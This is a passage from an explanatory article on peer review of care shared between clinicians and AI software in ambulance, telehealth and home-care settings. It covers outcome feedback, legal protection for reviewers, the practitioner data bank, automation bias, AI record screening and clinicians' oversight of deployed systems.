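Reviewers at a telehealth company can read chat transcripts and prescriptions, and watch the video if the company keeps it. If the clinician treats a hospital's patients, the hospital must evaluate the clinician's performance too, but no hospital has to review care that a company provides directly to patients. A lawyer interviewed for Credentialing Resource Center's *Five Steps for Effective Telemedicine Credentialing, Privileging, and Peer Review* points out that distance complicates corrective action. If a hospital ends the privileges of a remote clinician who never had a medical staff appointment, that clinician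 may be able to sue without first going through a hearing.

### What reviewers don't find out

Reviewers of ambulance care often never learn what happened to the patient. The San Francisco Emergency Medical Services Agency's *Documentation of Prehospital Care* (2026), a draft policy, defines the crew's report as covering dispatch to handover at a medical facility. A reviewer can read why the crew suspected a stroke, but needs the hospital's record to learn whether the scan confirmed it. When a crew leaves someone at home, there may be no hospital record. A paramedic who wrongly decides that a breathless woman can stay at home may hear nothing more about her and make the same decision again.

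US privacy law generally lets a hospital share a patient's outcome with an ambulance agency for quality review if both treated the patient. The obstacles are mostly practical, such as separate record systems with no common patient number. An agency can begin by searching its own records for second calls to the same patient within three days and by telephoning a sample of the people its crews left at home. Telehealth companies can also follow up with their patients.

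Even in hospitals, the people monitoring a prediction system learn about outcomes late. A confirmed diagnosis of sepsis typically takes days to weeks to reach them, according to *Validation is not enough*, a study of how clinical AI performs after installation. Missing readings, changes in how often alerts fire, and slower staff responses show up sooner. These signals can't establish that a decision was wrong, but reviewers can use them to decide where to look.

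Knowing the outcome can distort a review, because people tend to judge the same decision more harshly when the patient did badly. Reviewers can reduce this bias by grading the decision on what the clinicians knew at the time and reading the outcome only afterward.

The record may also leave out what the AI displayed. If the chart records only that the physician doubled the dose, a reviewer will assume the idea was the physician's. A hospital imaging system described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) avoids this by logging each result with its inputs, the time, the model version and what the clinician did with it. Clinicians can mark whether they agree, and a negative rating opens a short list of reasons.

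A home programme would need the same log. It would also have to record when the software raised no alert, since a nurse may have relied on the lack of an alert when deciding not to call.

### Legal protection for candid review

A reviewer who criticises a colleague in writing worries that the colleague might sue and that an injured patient's lawyer might obtain the criticism and use it in court.

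The federal Health Care Quality Improvement Act protects reviewers from paying damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave the physician notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believed that their action would improve care and that the facts justified it. This protection has exceptions, including civil rights claims. The Act concerns action against physicians, so a medical director who disciplines a paramedic has to look to state law for protection.

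The rules that keep review documents out of court also come mostly from state law. Nearly every state has a statute for this, but legislators often wrote these statutes with hospital committees in mind, and coverage of reviews done outside hospitals varies.

- **Ambulance agencies.** Texas law expressly makes the records of ambulance providers' review committees confidential. Many states were less clear or gave no protection when EMS1 looked at the question some years ago.
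- **Telehealth companies.** Much depends on whether the state treats the company as a health care provider or as a business that supplies doctors. In *Reginelli v. Boggs* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld an order to disclose a performance file on an emergency physician. The company that supplied the physician to a hospital had created the file, and the court held that the company wasn't a provider of the kind the statute protected.
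- **Home-care providers.** A licensed home health agency has a good argument in states whose statutes cover licensed health facilities, and a weaker one where they list only hospitals and physicians' groups.

The Pennsylvania case is a warning for any hospital that relies on a contractor's clinicians to treat patients at home. If the contractor reviews its own physician and emails the result to the hospital, both organisations may be unable to keep the review confidential. Having the hospital's own committee conduct the review, or having both organisations work through a Patient Safety Organization, is safer. The hospital and contractor need to agree on the arrangement before anything goes wrong.

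Peer review laws generally protect the reviewers' analysis but leave the underlying facts available to the patient. A log of the software's proposals is probably one of those facts, because the system creates it during ordinary care, and a hospital couldn't make it secret by giving it to a committee. If the hospital wants the developer to fix a fault, it can send the software version, inputs and output but leave out the committee's opinion of the physician, since sharing that opinion might forfeit its protection.

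### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Peer review protects patients at other organizations only if those organizations learn of its more serious results. The US health department has run the National Practitioner Data Bank for this purpose since 1990. The data bank records, among other things, malpractice payments, state action against licences, and certain losses of hospital privileges. Patients can't search it. Hospitals must check it when a clinician applies for privileges and every two years after that. Credentialing Resource Center notes that a hospital relying on a distant site's credentialing must still check the data bank before granting privileges.

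A hospital must report the emergency suspension of a physician's privileges to the Data Bank if it lasts more than 30 days, according to Susan Lapenta, another of Remaley's colleagues. Lapenta generally prefers to ask a physician who may be unwell to voluntarily stop operating until a health evaluation is complete. That can protect patients just as quickly, but it may leave no record for the next hospital to find. For hospitals that do their own credentialing of remote clinicians, the lawyer interviewed by Credentialing Resource Center suggests requiring immediate notice if the distant site dismisses a clinician or another facility suspends one.

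The Data Bank is also less informative about paramedics. It includes state action against a paramedic's licence, but a medical director who withdraws a paramedic's permission to practise generally doesn't have to report it. Malpractice settlements can be missing from it too, because a payment made only on behalf of a company need not name the clinician.

No comparable record exists for AI systems. The FDA publishes recalls and reports of harm for software that is legally a device, and lawsuits produce court records. But if ten hospitals switched off the same dosing program because it proposed dangerous doses, an eleventh would have no register to check.

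The FDA's list of cleared devices shows which products may be sold, but not how they later performed. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three.

A register could start by copying the 30-day rule. An organisation that restricted or switched off clinical AI for safety reasons would report the product, the version and the reason. The organisation would need legal protection from the developer, much as reviewers need protection from the physicians they review.

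### Reviewing a decision shared with AI

Reviewers need to judge the AI's proposal and the clinician's actions separately. The table applies this to the woman with heart failure.

| Finding | How it could happen | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | She has retained fluid, and the physician approves the double dose | The committee that monitors the software, as part of its totals |
| Both wrong | Her scale is faulty, and the physician decides to double the dose before seeing the same proposal | The physician, the developer and whoever maintains the scale |
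| Clinician wrongly overrode | The fluid is real, but the physician keeps the old dose and she gets worse | The physician's reviewers, and the software committee if false alarms had taught the physician to ignore it |
| Clinician wrongly accepted | The paramedic sees the coat but stays silent, and the physician approves the dose | The reviewers of both clinicians, the programme's managers and the developer |

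In an ordinary record, "both wrong" and "clinician wrongly accepted" look the same because both appear as a bad proposal and a matching order. They need different remedies. A physician who independently chose the wrong dose may need better information or training. One who gave up a correct view because of the software shows automation bias, which may also affect other physicians using the same screen. Reviewers can tell the two apart only if someone recorded the physician's view before the proposal appeared, and they shouldn't guess if no one did.

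The table leaves out cases in which a clinician correctly rejects a bad proposal from the AI. These cases rarely come up for review because the patient is unharmed, but they are near misses, and the developer should be told about them.

*From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on AI in intensive care, notes that clinicians remain accountable when they follow wrong advice from the software, and may also face questions when they override a warning that proves correct. If reviewers examine only overrides that ended badly, physicians will learn that agreeing with the software is safer for their careers. Committees should judge decisions to follow the software by the same standard, and include a random sample of cases in which nothing went wrong.

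Counting overrides can't replace peer review because the count doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Suppose two services each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are wrong, and clinicians at both override 20%. At the first, they override 160 wrong proposals and 40 right ones, which leaves 80 wrong decisions if every override reverses the result. At the second, they override 60 wrong proposals and 140 right ones, which leaves 280 wrong decisions. The software alone would have produced 200 wrong decisions, so clinicians reduced errors at the first service and increased them at the second with the same override rate.

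The American Medical Association has also argued that physicians, developers and health care organisations have distinct duties and that each should answer for its own part, according to a brief reported by Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Peer review committees can follow that principle only if they have some authority over the developer. A hospital can restrict a physician's privileges, but it can only ask the developer to investigate unless its contract gives it more power.

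### Why one software error calls for a wider search

When a physician makes one bad dosing decision, reviewers don't usually recheck the care of every patient that physician has treated. The mistake may have come from tiredness or an interruption, and the next patient may have received good care. Hospitals sometimes recheck a radiologist's old scans, but generally after finding repeated mistakes.

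The same version of the software tends to make similar proposals from similar readings, even if a language model words them differently each time. Reviewers who confirm an error therefore have reason to look for every similar case.

For the dosing program, the developer could first rerun the case to see whether the error recurs, then search the logs for the same pattern, perhaps a sudden rise in weight with no change in oxygen level or pulse. The logs won't show whether a patient was weighed in a coat, so the search has to rely on indirect signs like this, and a person has to check the results. Patients who are still taking a doubtful dose need a call before anyone finishes the analysis.

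Suppose 50 programmes use the version for 90 days and each receives 20 proposals a day. If 1% of those 90,000 proposals fit the pattern, 900 need checking. Any one hospital would find about 18 in its own records. Only the developer, or a body with access to every programme's logs, can find the rest, so contracts should require the developer to search for them and warn its other customers.

Meanwhile, the hospital needs a way to stop the errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that organisations approve each update as a formal change and keep the ability to suspend the software or return to an earlier version. The developer should test whether the earlier version has the same fault, because returning to it won't help if it does. The paper also warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one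 group of patients. The search results should therefore be reported separately for each hospital, equipment generation and patient group.

### AI that screens records for review

Human reviewers can read only a small share of the records ambulance crews write. The fire department in Henderson, Nevada, responds to about 45,000 incidents a year and turned to AI to flag records for people to review, according to its account on the trade site FireRescue1. It had previously checked high-risk calls and random samples, which left most calls unreviewed. Reviewers would have about 43 records to read each week if the AI flagged 5% of them, or about nine if it flagged 1%.

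Studies so far give only partial evidence that such screening works. In an early test on 150 records from two large urban ambulance agencies, GPT-4 and two experts checked the crews' care of heart patients against national measures. The experts agreed with each other 91% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 76% of the time on whether the crew had documented an ECG and given aspirin, and it was no faster than they were. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so a service would probably get better results today.

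ESO (2026), which sells record software to ambulance services, lists a newer study by Harmon and colleagues in which language models performed well at finding children's asthma attacks in ambulance records. That could help a medical director collect every asthma case for review, but judging whether the crew treated each child properly is harder.

Researchers have tested that kind of judgement on hospital records. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* gave commercial language models 288 emergency department cases that automatic rules had selected for quality review. The models were about equally good at telling cases with a missed diagnosis from the others, but they differed in how readily they called a case a miss. Two services with equally capable models could therefore send their reviewers very different numbers of cases. The study also treats agreement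 with physicians as separate from success at finding missed diagnoses, so a vendor that reports only agreement hasn't shown how many poor decisions its product overlooks. *Automated quality assurance for emergency department documentation* compared an AI auditor with physicians on 17 simulated chest pain cases, which is too few to estimate how many poor decisions the auditor overlooks.

A greater danger is that the AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the AI it is checking. *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 language models could check 50 hospital discharge summaries against 46 questions. The best models scored about 0.5 for agreement with clinicians, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All 11 struggled to recognise when the documentation was unclear. If the same is true of ambulance records, adding a second model from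 another company may help little with the cases that most need human review.

In ambulance services, AI may also have written the record. NEMSIS's *A Legal Perspective on the Use of AI in EMS* (2026), a set of training slides, lists drafting the crew's narrative and reviewing charts among current uses. For the woman with heart failure, three programs could rely on the same false weight reading: one to propose the dose, another to write "weight up 1.5 kg, diuretic increased", and a third to find the treatment consistent with the weight.

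Evidence from outside the record is the best protection against problems the AI reviewer misses. A person should review any case followed by a second ambulance call, an unplanned admission or a complaint from a relative, however well the AI scores the chart. People should also review a random sample of charts without seeing the AI's scores, so that the service can estimate how many problems the AI misses.

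*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, supports a mixed approach. It warns that occasional clinician review alone will probably miss important failures, and that asking clinicians to check every message tires them and leads to mistakes. The signs it gives of a working system include changes to the AI after clinicians find problems, and growing agreement between human and automated reviewers. Growing agreement is a reliable sign only if the human reviewers can't see the automated verdict, because automation bias would also increase agreement.

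### Whether clinicians keep checking after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use. The article concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

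That conclusion goes further than the finding. The article doesn't give the review's title, authors or journal, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal. A study may also leave out a mechanism that the hospital has. Even if the 12 were a random sample with complete reports, they could all lack such a mechanism when up to about 22% of deployments have one.

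The claim isn't true of every deployment. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes RAPIDx AI, a trial at several sites that built feedback from doctors and nurses into the deployment, although that feedback may stop when the trial ends. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a stronger counterexample, in which clinicians gave feedback as they used an AI agent inside the health record, engineers changed the agent when problems appeared, and the team then measured whether the changes worked.

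Such working examples remain rare, according to the second paper, so Yesil is probably right about the general pattern. Both counterexamples concern AI that clinicians use inside hospitals or their record systems. Working examples are even rarer in ambulance services, given that few of the publications Miles and colleagues reviewed described sustained use.
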